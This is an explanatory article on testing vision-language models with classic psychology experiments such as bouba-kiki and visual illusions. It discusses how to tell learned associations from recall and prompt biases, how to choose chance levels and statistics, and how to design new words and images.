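# Classic psychology experiments as tests of vision-language models: telling real associations from answers produced by the prompt

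## What is borrowed, and three ways to get a human-like answer

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text together and either scores how well they match or answers in text. In recent years, researchers have given these models experiments that psychologists devised for people. One of the best known is the bouba-kiki experiment, which uses two pseudowords, or invented words. Most people match "bouba" to a rounded shape and "kiki" to a spiky one, and psychologists take this as evidence of a link between speech sounds and visual form. A VLM that gives the same answer may not contain a similar link, because it can reach that answer in ways an ordinary participant can't.

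### Two kinds of model

The simpler kind of VLM only scores how well an image and a text match. The standard example, CLIP, has an image encoder and a text encoder, two networks that turn their inputs into vectors (lists of numbers) in one shared space. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained both networks on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. At each training step, the networks received a batch of N pairs and were adjusted to raise the cosine similarity between the vectors in each true pair and lower it for the N² − N false pairings. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way.

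CLIP writes no sentences, so an experimenter has to supply the candidate answers. Kouwenhoven, Shahrasbi and Verhoef (2025), in *Cross-modal Associations in Vision and Language Models*, put each pseudoword into a short caption ("The label for this image is …") and looked for the caption that best matched the picture. If s₁ and s₂ are the similarities of two captions to the image, the probability of caption 1 is

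p₁ = exp(c·s₁) / (exp(c·s₁) + exp(c·s₂))

where c is a scale that CLIP learns in training. Radford and colleagues capped c at 100. At that ceiling a gap of 0.01 between the similarities already gives 73% against 27%, so a preference that looks firm can rest on a very small difference between vectors.

The VLMs that most people use are chat models, which generate text. *Empirical Recipes for Efficient and Compact Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes how the field moved to this design, from paired encoders like CLIP's to systems in which a language model writes its answer from an image encoder's output. Vo (2026), in *From Pixels to Prompts*, names three parts of these systems: the image encoder, the language model, and a mechanism that connects them.

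The image encoder divides the drawing into patches, for example squares of 16 by 16 pixels, and computes a vector for each. The connecting layer converts these vectors into the format that the language model uses for words. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA, an open model in which this conversion is a single matrix multiplication. The converted patches then join the words of the prompt in one sequence. In Qwen 2.5 VL, according to *A failure of Imagination* (2026), the language model handles the patches like any other token (a word or a piece of one).

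From this sequence the language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. As *Visual hallucination detection in large vision-language models via evidential conflict* (2025) sets out, the system takes the most probable token, adds it to the text and runs the computation again, until it reaches a stop signal. It can also draw a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, in which case the same question may get different answers on different runs. For an answer made of the tokens x₁, x₂ and so on, Liu and colleagues' formula comes to

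p(answer | image, instruction) = p(x₁ | image, instruction) × p(x₂ | image, instruction, x₁) × …

In this formula, the answer depends on the picture, the wording of the question, the order of the options and everything the language model learned from its training text. No term isolates the picture's influence, so an experimenter can estimate it only by varying one factor at a time and checking whether the answer changes.

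The two kinds of model share parts. Liu and colleagues took LLaVA's image encoder from CLIP and left it unchanged throughout their training, and Qwen 2.5 VL's encoder first goes through a CLIP-style training stage. Kouwenhoven and colleagues give this reuse as a reason for studying CLIP. But a chat model that reuses CLIP's image encoder doesn't use its text encoder, so its representation of the word "kiki" comes from the language model. CLIP may therefore have a link between spelling and shape that the chat model lacks, or the chat model may have one that CLIP lacks.

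### The experiments

Ćwiek, Fuchs and colleagues (2022), in *The bouba/kiki effect is robust across cultures and writing systems*, ran the bouba-kiki experiment online with speakers of 25 languages. Participants saw a rounded outline and a spiky one, heard a recorded voice say "bouba" or "kiki", and were asked which shape matched the sound. A second trial used the other word, and the order of the words varied at random. This is a forced choice, meaning that participants must pick one of the listed options. An answer is congruent if it matches the one people usually give, and Ćwiek and colleagues credited a participant with the effect only if both answers were congruent.

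Many other experimenters show people both shapes and both words at once and ask them to pair them up. That version is easier to pass, since anyone who is sure about one word can match the other by elimination. Wolfgang Köhler ran the original experiment in 1929 with the words "takete" and "baluba". V. S. Ramachandran and Edward Hubbard popularised it in 2001 with "bouba" and "kiki", which gave the effect its present name.

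Researchers still disagree about why people match "kiki" with spiky shapes and "bouba" with round ones. The sharp onsets of "kiki" may resemble sharp turns in an outline, and people may link "bouba" to round shapes because they round their lips to say it. The printed letters b, o, u and a are also rounder than k and i, so Ćwiek and colleagues used recorded speech and recruited readers of ten different scripts.

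A VLM receives the word in a prompt as tokens, which are entries in a vocabulary, so it gets neither the sound nor the look of the letters. It can learn from the contexts in which spellings appear. Ćwiek and colleagues cite a finding that English nouns for round things, such as "ball" and "balloon", tend to contain rounded vowels and lip consonants, while nouns for angular things, such as "spike" and "cactus", more often contain a hard k. A model trained on captions could pick up this regularity and extend it to an invented word. Loakman, Li and Lin (2024), in *With Ears to See and Eyes to Hear*, mention another possible source, training texts that explicitly discuss the sounds of words. The model version of the experiment therefore tests a link between spelling and shape. Here, "sound symbolism", which means a non-arbitrary link between a word's sound and a property such as shape or size,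 is a label carried over from the human work.

Researchers have borrowed a good deal else:

- *Size symbolism.* Loakman and colleagues adapted Edward Sapir's experiment of 1929, in which people give the name "mil" to small objects and "mal" to large ones.
- *Visual illusions.* In the Müller-Lyer figure two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends; Watanabe (2026), in *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, drew new versions of this and 24 other illusions.
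- *Perspective-taking.* Prunty, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Visuospatial Perspective Taking in Multimodal Language Models*, showed models a room from above, with a person standing near a 6 or a 9 on the floor, and asked which number that person sees. *Egocentric Bias in Vision-Language Models* (2026) poses a similar problem with a monkey and a card.
- *Intuitive physics.* Schulze Buschoff, Akata and colleagues (2023), in *Visual cognition in multimodal large language models*, used photographs of wooden block towers and asked whether each tower was stable.
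- *Visual search.* *Do vision-language models search like humans?* (2026) takes up tasks such as finding a T among Ls, and uses the number of tokens a model spends on reasoning as a stand-in for reaction time.

Larger collections now exist. *Visual Language Models show widespread visual deficits on neuropsychological tests* (2025) reports on 51 tests from six clinical and experimental batteries. In *CogGym*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) converted 258 experiments from 100 papers into a common format, with text, images or video as stimuli, and gave them to 50 models. The experiments cover topics from physical reasoning to moral judgement. Many of the questions have no correct answer, so the models' answers can only be compared with the pattern of human answers.

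One attraction of borrowing is that researchers already know how people respond, so they can state in advance what a human-like answer would be. The stimuli are usually simple enough to redraw and vary. Psychologists also built each experiment to isolate one process, which ordinary benchmarks rarely do. In *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026) write that such experiments serve to decide between competing hypotheses, and that certain conditions matter most for that decision. The two lines of the Müller-Lyer figure are equally long, so a reported difference in length must come from something else. In the task with the number on the floor, Prunty and colleagues asked separate questions about what the symbol is, which way the person faces, whether the person can see the symbol and how it looks from there, so they could tell where an error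 occurred.

*Position* (2025), which calls for an end to evaluating AI with human tests, points out that psychological tests are calibrated on human populations, and that a score on one does not show a human-like trait in a language model. The objection is strongest against intelligence and personality tests, where a single score stands for a trait. An experiment like bouba-kiki compares conditions, and this can be done within one model without any human norm. Part of the objection still applies, because psychologists isolated the process they were studying by ruling out the other explanations that were plausible for people. They seldom had to consider whether a participant already knew most of the published work on the experiment, which a model may have been trained on.

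### Three routes to "kiki"

Suppose a researcher shows a chat model a drawing of a spiky star and asks for a one-word answer to which name suits it better, "kiki" or "bouba". The model outputs "kiki". At least three processes could have produced that word.

A human-like answer may come from a learned association between features of the stimulus and the answer, one that holds for new items and does not depend on the prompt naming it. In that case, the model links letter patterns like those in "kiki" more closely to spiky outlines than those in "bouba", whether or not anyone wrote about these two words. This route interests most researchers because it would reveal something about how the model represents words and shapes.

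The answer may instead come from recalling descriptions of a famous experiment. Encyclopaedia articles, textbooks and popular science pieces repeat that people call the spiky shape "kiki". A model that has learned this needs only to recognise that the star is spiky. Loakman and colleagues kept the original pair of words in their test as a reference point because the link could come straight from the training data. Watanabe describes the same ambiguity for illusions, where a model may answer that one line looks longer because it has identified the Müller-Lyer figure and learned what people report about it.

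Recall will matter more in some experiments than in others. Schulze Buschoff and colleagues argued that memorised solutions were very unlikely in their case, since the correct answers were stored in data files separate from the pictures. That is a fair argument about individual block towers, but it does not apply to an effect that can be described in one sentence and is widely discussed in prose. Wu and colleagues tested recognition directly by asking models to name the paper behind an experiment from its materials alone. The best model gave the exact title in 29 of 175 cases. For the three models with the highest recognition rates, the researchers found no significant relation between how close the recalled title was to the real one and how well the answers fitted human data. But most of those experiments are far less famous than bouba-kiki, which is also named after its stimulus words.

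The third way to get a human-like answer is through the prompt. An instruction can prompt the expected answer by mentioning the effect, and the layout can do the same without any hint. Some models have a position bias, a preference for options in a particular place in the list. Loakman and colleagues noticed that LLaVA favoured whichever pseudoword came first. Others have a label bias, a preference for a particular word or letter whatever the image shows. In the example, "kiki" came first, so a model that always picks the first option would have answered "kiki" for any image. Shah and colleagues make the general point that asking a model a question in words, as one would ask a person, shifts the risk of misreading to the question itself.

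One answer cannot tell these routes apart. They do predict different things once the researcher changes the test.

| Change to the test | Association | Recall of the experiment | Prompt or fixed habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| New pseudowords, such as "kitaki" and "gugagu" | Congruent preference remains, perhaps weaker | Preference falls towards chance | Position habit continues; a preference for the word "kiki" has nothing to act on |
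| Reversed image: a rounded shape replaces the spiky one | Answer switches to "bouba" | Answer switches to "bouba" | Position or label habit gives the same answer as before |
| Instruction stops mentioning the effect | Answer stays | Answer may stay, since the famous words are a cue in themselves | A preference that came from the hint disappears; a habit stays |
| Options change places | Same word | Same word | Position habit gives the other word; label habit gives the same word |

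Using new words is the most effective way to separate association from recall. Reversing the image helps little in the bouba-kiki test, because the remembered finding covers both shapes. With illusions, reversal exposes a memorized answer such as "the top line", which becomes wrong when the arrowheads trade places, but it doesn't expose a memorized rule about which arrowheads make a line look longer, because that rule also applies to the reversed figure.

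Detecting fixed habits requires both changing the image (reversal) and changing the order of the options (swapping). Two images and two orders give four combinations. A model with a reliable association gives the congruent answer in all four, while a model that always picks the first option, or always outputs "kiki", does so in only two. Swapping the options with only a spiky image would expose the model that always picks the first option, but the model that always outputs "kiki" would still get a perfect score. With only spiky images and "kiki" always listed first, all three models would look equally human-like.

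A real model may follow more than one route. A strong position bias can hide a weak association, and a model with no association can score well on the famous pair and at chance on every other pair. New words also do not settle one borderline case. Phonetics books state the general rule that sounds like k and t go with angular shapes and sounds like m and b with round ones, and a model could apply this rule to "kitaki" as a linguistics student would. Its answers would then match those of a model with a direct link between spelling and shape. Watanabe runs into the same limit with illusions, because answers that follow the drawing may still reflect what the model has learned about how people describe such figures.

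## Choosing the experiment and fixing the score in advance

A researcher has to know how people answer before calling a model's answers human-like. For bouba-kiki, popular accounts often put the effect at 95% or more, a figure that goes back to Ramachandran and Hubbard's demonstrations, while Ćwiek and colleagues found 72% in their experiment with 25 languages. The two figures come from different tasks and ways of counting, so the researcher has to decide which one to compare a model's score with.

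### How many people show the effect

Ramachandran and Hubbard showed people both shapes and both words together, so each participant made only one decision. Ćwiek and colleagues analysed answers from 917 people and counted a participant as a match only if both answers were congruent. 72% of participants met this standard. The share of single answers that were congruent was therefore between 72%, if all the other participants gave no congruent answers, and 86%, if they all gave one.

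Counting explains only part of the gap to 95%, and the task probably explains some of the rest. Ćwiek and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Alan Nielsen and Drew Rendall in which congruent answers fell from 80% to 60% when people saw the shapes one after the other instead of together.

The average also combines very different rates across languages, from 100% of Swedish speakers to 36% of Romanian speakers. Romanian has a word *bubă*, used with small children for a cut or other wound, which may lead Romanian speakers to associate "bouba" with sharp things. The rate was reliably above 50% in 17 of the 25 languages. For a model prompted in English, the English speakers are the natural comparison group, and Kouwenhoven and colleagues used them.

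People also match "bouba" to the round shape more reliably than they match "kiki" to the spiky one. On first trials, speakers of 22 languages reliably made the first match, but speakers of only 11 reliably made the second. Ćwiek and colleagues suggest that "bouba" contains more of the features that go with roundness, or that people like curved outlines. A researcher who reports only a combined percentage can't tell whether a model has the same asymmetry.

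Other versions of the experiment measure different things. Maurer, Pathman and Mondloch (2006) tested 20 children aged two and a half and 20 adults with four pairs of shapes and four pairs of words that differed in their vowels. Participants matched two shapes with two words, and the children did about as well as the adults. In 2013 Nielsen and Rendall showed people one shape at a time and asked them to make up a name for it. Participants could not solve this task by elimination, but they still favoured the expected sounds.

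Memory tests give a much smaller effect. *The influence of iconicity and autistic traits on novel word learning* tested how well people in Brazil, India, Japan and the United States recognised pairings of new words and pictures. People in all four countries recognised more congruent pairings than incongruent ones, but the advantage was only 0.18 to 0.31 standard deviations.

Each version of the experiment has a counterpart for models. A chat model given two shapes and two words in one prompt is doing Maurer's task, and one given a single word per conversation and asked to choose between two shapes is doing Ćwiek's. Kouwenhoven and colleagues had CLIP pick the best label for a single picture from a long list, which they compare to Nielsen and Rendall's naming task. A model's score on one version is not evidence that it falls short of people tested on another.

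### Why people match these words and shapes

The cause of the human effect also matters when choosing an experiment, because a model can share that cause only if its inputs carry the relevant information. One theory attributes the link to articulation, such as rounding the lips for "bouba", while others attribute it to acoustics. The k in "kiki" interrupts the voice with silence and then a burst of high frequencies, whereas the voice continues throughout "bouba", at lower frequencies. Fort and Schwartz (2022), in *Resolving the bouba-kiki effect enigma by rooting iconic sound symbolism*, list continuity, pitch and several other acoustic cues that researchers have proposed, along with movements of the tongue, lips and hands.

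Fort and Schwartz suggest that the effect comes from the physics of objects. Round things tend to make lower and more continuous sounds than spiky things when they roll or hit a surface. According to *The development of crossmodal intuitive physics and its relation to crossmodal correspondences*, a conference abstract, the same two acoustic properties distinguish round from spiky pseudowords, and the sounds expected of round objects from those expected of spiky ones when they roll. If so, people could learn the link from experience. There is some sign that the effect develops with age, since evidence for it under the age of three is mixed and children aged six to eight show it more weakly than older ones.

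Spelling is another possible explanation. In an earlier experiment that Ćwiek and colleagues discuss, English speakers rated how well pseudowords fitted shapes. The angularity of the letters determined the ratings when participants read the words, and the sounds made no difference, but both mattered when they heard the words. Ćwiek and colleagues asked other people to match "bouba" and "kiki", written in nine non-Roman scripts, to the shapes by appearance alone. Congruent matches ranged from 45% for Thai to 76% for Cyrillic, but a script's score did not reliably predict how its readers had done with the recorded words. Speakers of languages with non-Roman scripts still showed the effect in 63% of cases, compared with 75% for the Roman alphabet.

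The strongest evidence that the effect can arise without language comes from chickens. In *Matching sounds to shapes*, Loconsole, Benavides-Varela and Regolin (2026) trained 42 three-day-old chicks to walk around a panel for food. The panel showed a shape with both round and spiky edges, so the training favoured neither. Each chick then chose 24 times between a round and a spiky shape while a hidden loudspeaker repeated "bouba" or "kiki". The chicks chose the round shape in 66% of trials with "bouba" and 44% with "kiki".

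For the second experiment, Loconsole and colleagues used 40 chicks on their first day of life, kept them apart from other chicks and gave them no training or reward. Each chick heard only one of the words during a six-minute test. With "bouba", 80% went to the round shape first, and the chicks spent an average of 200 seconds exploring it, against 58 seconds for the spiky shape. With "kiki", only 25% went to the round shape first, and the chicks spent an average of 44 seconds on it, against 144 for the spiky shape.

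Scientific American's *‘Mind-blowing’ baby chick study challenges a theory of how humans evolved language* points out that chickens can't pronounce either word, which counts against the articulation theory. They can't read either, but pronunciation and reading may still strengthen the effect in people. With only one pair of words, the experiments can't show which property of the sound the chicks responded to. The evolutionary explanation also has a gap, because chimpanzees, gorillas and a bonobo called Kanzi all failed similar tests. Loconsole and colleagues attribute these failures to the apes' earlier training and the way experimenters rewarded them. Kanzi could already match up to 500 sounds and pictures, and Jared Taglialatela, a co-author of the bonobo study, told Scientific American that Kanzi may have been trying to guess what the new words meant.

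If the human effect begins in hearing, a model that takes only text and images can't acquire it in the same way.

### What changes when the participant is a model

Replacing speech with written words also affects the human side of the comparison. Loakman and colleagues gave their ten human raters written words so that they had the same task as the models. But readers, unlike the models, see the shapes of the letters, and they may pronounce an unfamiliar spelling in different ways. If letter shapes influenced the raters, some of the difference between them and a model has nothing to do with sound symbolism.

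The pictures often change as well. Loakman and colleagues replaced the abstract outlines with generated pictures of 25 things, such as a bird, a bed and a ghost, each in a spiky and a rounded version. A model is less likely to have seen these pictures before, and the task is closer to practical uses such as naming a product. However, a spiky bird may differ from a rounded one in more than its outline, and the rates psychologists obtained with abstract shapes no longer apply, so new pictures need new human raters. Loakman and colleagues also asked which of two names better suited a picture, whereas Ćwiek and colleagues asked which of two shapes better suited a word.

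An experiment on visual memory shows how much the format of a stimulus can matter. In *Pixels over Symbols*, Bai, Lei and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks to judge whether an object matched an earlier one in category, identity or position. Some networks received images through a pretrained image encoder, while others received a code listing the object's category, identity, position, rotation and size. Groups of 20 people did 12 of the tasks, and the researchers correlated people's and networks' success across trials to see whether the same trials were hard for both.

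The networks that received images matched people better than those that received codes in all 18 conditions, with a correlation 0.20 higher on average. The networks that received codes were more accurate, reaching 93–99% in validation against 70–81% for those that received images, so Bai and colleagues used earlier versions of them, with about 80% accuracy, for the comparison. The match with people was probably worse with codes because they make every object equally unlike every other, so nothing in them leads a network to confuse the particular objects that people confuse. When the researchers kept the memory component of a network trained on codes and retrained only its input and output layers on images, the correlation rose to 0.446, almost the same as for a network trained entirely on images (0.452).

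The result from Bai and colleagues is a reason not to replace a drawing with the phrase "a spiky shape" in a test of human-like behaviour. The phrase is the same for every spiky drawing, so a researcher who uses it cannot test whether the drawings that divide people also divide the model. However, Bai and colleagues did not show one VLM the same stimuli in two formats, and they could not separate the effect of images from that of the encoder's earlier training. They also tested several VLMs, which reproduced the pattern of human answers less well than most of the networks trained on images, even though one of the VLMs, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was more accurate than people.

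The last change is in what counts as a participant. *Cross-Modal Associations in Creativity* (Illion, Wang and Gabora, 2026) asked people and chatbots to match sets of ten invented words to ten images, where guessing would get 10% right. It compared 25 people with 15 runs each of ChatGPT and Gemini, and treated each run as a participant in the statistics. On average, people got about 20% right, ChatGPT 40% and Gemini 50%. People differ in their languages, lives and tastes, while runs of one model differ because of chance in the choice of tokens and the sets of words each run received. Fifteen runs can show that this version of Gemini would do well again on similar material, but they are not a sample of models in the way that 25 students are a sample of students.

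Ćwiek and colleagues tested hundreds of people on a single pair of pseudowords, so they could generalise to other speakers but not to other pseudowords. A study of one model has only one participant, so it needs a variety of words and pictures to support any general claim.

### What counts as chance

A researcher should fix the score before seeing any answers, because the same answers can look like a success under one score and a failure under another. Suppose a model chooses the right shape for "bouba" in 90% of cases and for "kiki" in 50%. Its average is 70%, close to the human figure of 72%, but the human figure is the share of people who got both words right. Scored that way, the model would get between 40% and 50%. Kouwenhoven and colleagues mention an earlier study of VLMs in which a small bouba-kiki effect appeared when the researchers counted only the best-matching label and disappeared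 when they used the probabilities of all the labels.

Take a responder with no association, who picks the round shape with probability r whichever word is in the question. This responder is right about "bouba" with probability r and about "kiki" with probability 1 − r, which averages to 50% for any r. If the two choices are independent, the probability of getting both right is

r × (1 − r)

This is 25% when r is one half and less for any other value. It can rise above 25% only if one choice influences the other. The table gives some typical cases.

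| What the responder does | Average over single questions | Both questions right |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses anew each time | 50% | 25% |
| Guesses once, then gives the other shape to the other word | 50% | 50% |
| Always picks the round shape | 50% | 0% |
| Always picks the left shape, and the shapes' positions vary at random | 50% | 25% |
| Always picks the left shape, and the shapes stay in place | 50% | 0% |

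Ćwiek and colleagues compared their 72% with 50%, the strictest of these chance levels, because people remember their first answer and may give the other shape to the second word. Kouwenhoven and colleagues used 25% for CLIP, which handles each word separately. That level also suits a chat model if each question starts a new conversation. If both questions are in one conversation, the model can answer the second by elimination, so the level should be 50%.

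A test with only one of the words needs a baseline that accounts for any existing preference between the shapes. In the first chick experiment, Loconsole and colleagues also tested 29 chicks with silence or classical music, and these chose the round shape 58% of the time. Measured from that baseline, the 66% for "bouba" is an effect of 8 points, half the 16 points measured from 50%. Testing both words and subtracting one result from the other also removes the preference. In the first experiment, 66% for "bouba" minus 44% for "kiki" gives a difference of 22 points. In the second, the difference in first approaches is 55 points. The same subtraction works for a model that favours one shape.

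### Cohen's kappa

When researchers compare a model's answers with human answers picture by picture, they often report Cohen's kappa along with the percentage of agreement. Kappa corrects for the agreement that two sets of answers would reach by accident:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement to expect if the two sets were unrelated but each kept its own share of "kiki" and "bouba". Suppose people call half the pictures "kiki", and the model outputs "kiki" for a share q of them. The expected agreement is then ½q + ½(1 − q), which is 50% whatever q is. GPT-4 agreed with the human raters on the original pair of words in 86% of cases under the standard instruction (a prompt that doesn't name the effect under study), so

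κ = (0.86 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.72

With balanced options, kappa is twice the agreement minus one. An agreement of 50% gives 0, and an agreement of 30% gives −0.40, which means that the answers depend on the picture, but in the opposite direction to people's answers.

Kappa becomes more informative when one answer is much more common. If people and model both gave "kiki" for 90% of the pictures, they would agree on 82% by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), and 86% agreement would give a kappa of only 0.22. Bai and colleagues apply the same formula to right and wrong answers. Two participants who are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of trials, even if their errors are unrelated.

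### Fifty pictures asked twice

Loakman and colleagues showed each of their 50 pictures twice per pair of names, with the names in both orders, so the 86% comes from 100 answers. If these were independent, the standard error would be √(0.86 × 0.14 / 100), or 3.5 percentage points, and the 95% interval would run from about 79% to 93%. But if a picture is clearly spiky, a model will probably choose the same name both times. If it did so for every picture, the second round would add no information, so the effective sample would be 50 and the interval would widen to about 76% to 96%.

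Between these extremes, the number of independent answers that N pictures asked k times are worth is

N × k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between answers about the same picture. With 50 pictures, 20 repeats and a correlation of 0.5, a thousand answers are worth about 95 independent ones. Further repeats can never bring the total above N/ρ, which is 100 here. More pictures would help much more. (A model that always picks the first name gives one right and one wrong answer per picture when the order changes. Its correlation is negative, and its score is exactly 50% every time, which is a product of the design.)

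Resampling whole items is an easy way to account for this structure. The researcher draws 50 pictures at random from the original 50, with replacement, so some appear several times and others not at all, and includes all the answers to each picture drawn. The researcher computes the score for this new set, repeats the procedure several thousand times and uses the middle 95% of the scores as the interval. Drawing single answers instead would count repeated answers to the same picture as new evidence and make the interval too narrow.

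What counts as an item depends on the claim. The 50 pictures show 25 things in two versions each, and a model that responds oddly to one ghost may respond oddly to the other. It is therefore safer to resample the 25 things and keep the two versions of each together. A claim about pseudowords in general also requires resampling the word pairs. Loakman and colleagues had seven pairs, including the original, and gave this small number as a reason for treating their study as a proof of concept.

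Ćwiek and colleagues had the same problem with languages. Speakers of the same language resemble each other, and so do related languages, so their statistical model allowed for both. The 95% interval around their 72% runs from 56% to 82%. If they had treated the 917 participants as independent, it would have run from about 69% to 75%.

### The majority and the individual

Loakman and colleagues counted a model's answer as correct if it matched the majority of the human raters. They acknowledge that this compares the model with an "ideal" human, and that a model may agree more often with some individual rater than with the majority. On average, though, a model that agrees with the majority more than half the time will agree less often with a rater picked at random, because individual raters sometimes disagree with the majority.

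The size of the difference depends on how often the raters agree with each other. For the original pair of words, Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.731. With balanced options, two raters would therefore give the same name to about 87% of the pictures. If all raters are equally consistent and all pictures are equally hard, each rater must choose the usual name about 93% of the time. A model that agrees with the majority on 86% of the pictures, and whose disagreements are spread randomly over the pictures, would agree with an individual rater on about 81%.

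GPT-4 falls six or seven points short of a human rater, whether agreement is measured with the majority or with individual raters. It agrees with the majority 86% of the time, compared with about 93% for a single rater. It agrees with individual raters about 81% of the time, compared with 87% between raters. The 86% and the 87% therefore should not be compared directly. The 93% and 81% are estimates that rest on assumptions, which a researcher can avoid by comparing each rater with the majority of the other nine, and the model with the same majorities.

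Scoring against the majority vote also treats a picture on which the raters split six to four like one on which they all agreed. On the split picture, a model whose repeated answers divided six to four in the same way would match people perfectly but score 60%, while a model that always gave the more popular name would score 100%. To test whether a model is divided where people are divided, it is better to correlate, across pictures, the share of people who choose a given name with the share of the model's answers that give it.

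Even a perfect model can't reach a correlation of 1 on this measure, because the human shares contain chance variation. Bai and colleagues estimated the limit by repeatedly splitting their 20 participants into two groups of ten and correlating the groups. Their best models reached 64% of the consistency between the human groups.

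## Making new images and words, with versions that reverse or remove the effect

With a famous stimulus, recall and association lead to the same answer, and repeating the question doesn't show which one produced it. The researcher needs new material, including versions in which the effect should reverse or disappear.

Ullman (2024), in *The Illusion-Illusion*, showed that recognition can badly mislead a model. Ullman chose ten well-known illusions and made a look-alike of each, in which appearance and reality agree. In the look-alike of the Müller-Lyer figure, the lines had plainly different lengths. An ordinary duck replaced the drawing that people can see as either a duck or a rabbit. Nine of the ten illusions also had a simplified control image, which tested whether a model could answer the question at all. Without this control, a model that calls any two lines equal would seem to have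 mistaken the look-alike for the illusion.

Of the eight models, GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini recognised the real illusions best, but they also treated most of the look-alikes as illusions. When the question began with "In the following visual illusion", they treated nearly all of the look-alikes this way. They also reported illusions in some of the control images. The other five models were unreliable on all three kinds of image. Ullman concluded that a model which reports an illusion in an ordinary picture has probably matched the real illusion to familiar pictures too. This inference is reasonable for these three models, but ten figures are too few to show how often this happens.

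### Pseudowords from letter classes

A researcher who invents words by ear may choose words that already sound round or spiky to them, so generating words by a rule is safer. *Kiki or Bouba?* (Alper and Averbuch-Elor, 2023) sorts letters into sharp and round classes, following earlier research on how people judge speech sounds, and combines only letters from the same class. *What does Kiki look like?* (Verhoef, Shahrasbi and Kouwenhoven, 2024) adopts the classes that Nielsen and Rendall had used with people.

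| | Alper and Averbuch-Elor | Verhoef and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp consonants | p, t, k, s, h, x | p, t, k |
| Sharp vowels | e, i | ee, ay, uh |
| Round consonants | b, d, g, m, n, l | m, n, l |
| Round vowels | o, u | oo, oh, ah |
| Neutral vowel | a | none |
| Form of the word | three syllables, the last repeating the first | two syllables |
| Examples | kitaki, bodubo | keepuh, loonah |
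| Words in each class | 324 | 81 |

In Alper and Averbuch-Elor's scheme, each class has six consonants and three vowels, including "a", which may appear in both classes. This makes 18 syllables per class. The last syllable of a word repeats the first, so only two syllables can vary, which gives 18 × 18 = 324 words. The other scheme has nine syllables per class and therefore 81 words. Verhoef and colleagues also tested single syllables that mix the classes, such as "koo", which has a sharp consonant and a round vowel. These can show whether a preference depends on the consonant or the vowel. In people both matter, but according to Fort and Schwartz consonants matter more.

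The two schemes disagree in ways that may affect a model more than a person. The letter u is round in "lunulu" but sharp in "puh", because it stands for different vowels. A model receives only the spelling, without the difference in sound that a listener hears. The letter h is a sharp consonant in the first scheme, but in the second it helps to spell both round and sharp vowels. "Bouba" would not count as a round word in the second scheme, which has no b. A model may therefore pass with one set of words and fail with the other, and Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested CLIP with both.

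Words generated by a rule aren't always new. "Maluma", from a famous pair that goes back to Köhler, is one of Alper and Averbuch-Elor's 324 round words. Their sharp words include "kikiki", and the two-syllable scheme produces "keekee", both close to the well-known "kiki". Some of the scheme's single syllables, such as "pay", "tee" and "moo", are English words. The researcher should remove all of these before the test, much as Loakman and colleagues kept the famous words out of their new pairs. It also makes sense to check how the model's tokenizer splits the words, so that the round and sharp words don't differ in their number of tokens.

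### Shapes from the same points

Verhoef and colleagues drew each new pair of shapes from ten points placed at random inside a circle. They joined the points with straight lines to make the spiky shape, and drew a smooth closed curve through the same points to make the round one. The two shapes have the same position and roughly the same size and proportions, so a difference in a model's answers most likely comes from the outline. The smooth curve tends to bulge beyond the straight lines, which makes the round shape slightly larger, but a researcher can remove this difference by scaling both shapes to the same area.

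Alper and Averbuch-Elor used the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion to generate pictures from the pseudowords. This suited their question of whether the words would affect the pictures, but such pictures can also differ in colour, texture and the kind of object they show. Kouwenhoven and colleagues therefore preferred drawn image pairs and used 17, eight of them new and nine from earlier experiments with people.

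Each shape also serves as the reversed image of its partner. Control images are harder to design for these shapes than for illusions, because a shape has no separate inducer (the part that causes the effect) to delete. One solution is an outline that is half curved and half straight. A model that answers "kiki" for most such outlines is probably biased toward that label, and the researcher can use how often it does so as a baseline for its other answers.

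### Asking the model to name the figure

A new drawing may still be recognisable. Any pair of equal lines with arrowheads is a Müller-Lyer figure, whatever its colours and size, so the researcher should ask the model in a separate conversation whether it can name the figure. Watanabe, Ueda and colleagues (2026) did this with a little-known illusion in *Vision-Language Models Reproduce a Human Mental-Extrapolation Bias in the Watanabe Illusion*. Four models never named it in 80 attempts, although the three commercial ones could name classical figures such as the Müller-Lyer.

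If a model can't name the figure, it probably isn't recalling that particular illusion, but it could still be recalling a more general rule, such as that people misjudge slanted lines. The check is even less useful for bouba-kiki, because a round shape, a spiky shape and two invented words may be enough to identify the experiment even when every item is new.

Researchers can also measure directly what a model has learned about people's answers. *Telling Is Not Seeing* (2026) redrew ten types of illusion that 256 people had already judged, then asked each model for its own answer and for the percentage of adults who would choose each option. The estimates picked out the images that mislead people well, with correlations of 0.66 to 0.76. The models' own answers were much less similar to people's, with correlations of 0.10 to 0.30. A model can therefore reproduce a published finding without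 answering in line with it. This means that a model's ability to name an illusion doesn't prove that its answers come from recall.

In the same study, outward-pointing and inward-pointing arrowheads both mislead people about the length of a line, but only the outward ones misled the model. The researchers' explanation is that the model counted part of the arrowhead as line, which matches the human error in only one of the two cases. If the study had used only outward arrowheads, the model would have seemed to share the human illusion.

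### Altering familiar images

When the researcher wants to know how strongly recall affects a model, the recognition check should instead confirm that the model recognises the original picture. The researcher then alters the picture so that the remembered answer becomes wrong. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, first showed five models 66 unaltered pictures of animals, logos, flags, chessboards and other familiar things. All five answered every question correctly, including how many legs the animal had. For illusions, they could give the name, the question usually asked about it and the correct answer.

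The researchers then added a leg to each animal, a stripe to the Adidas logo, and similar small changes to other pictures. Average accuracy across seven kinds of picture fell to 17.05%, and 75.70% of the answers would have been right before the change. Accuracy for animals was 2.12%.

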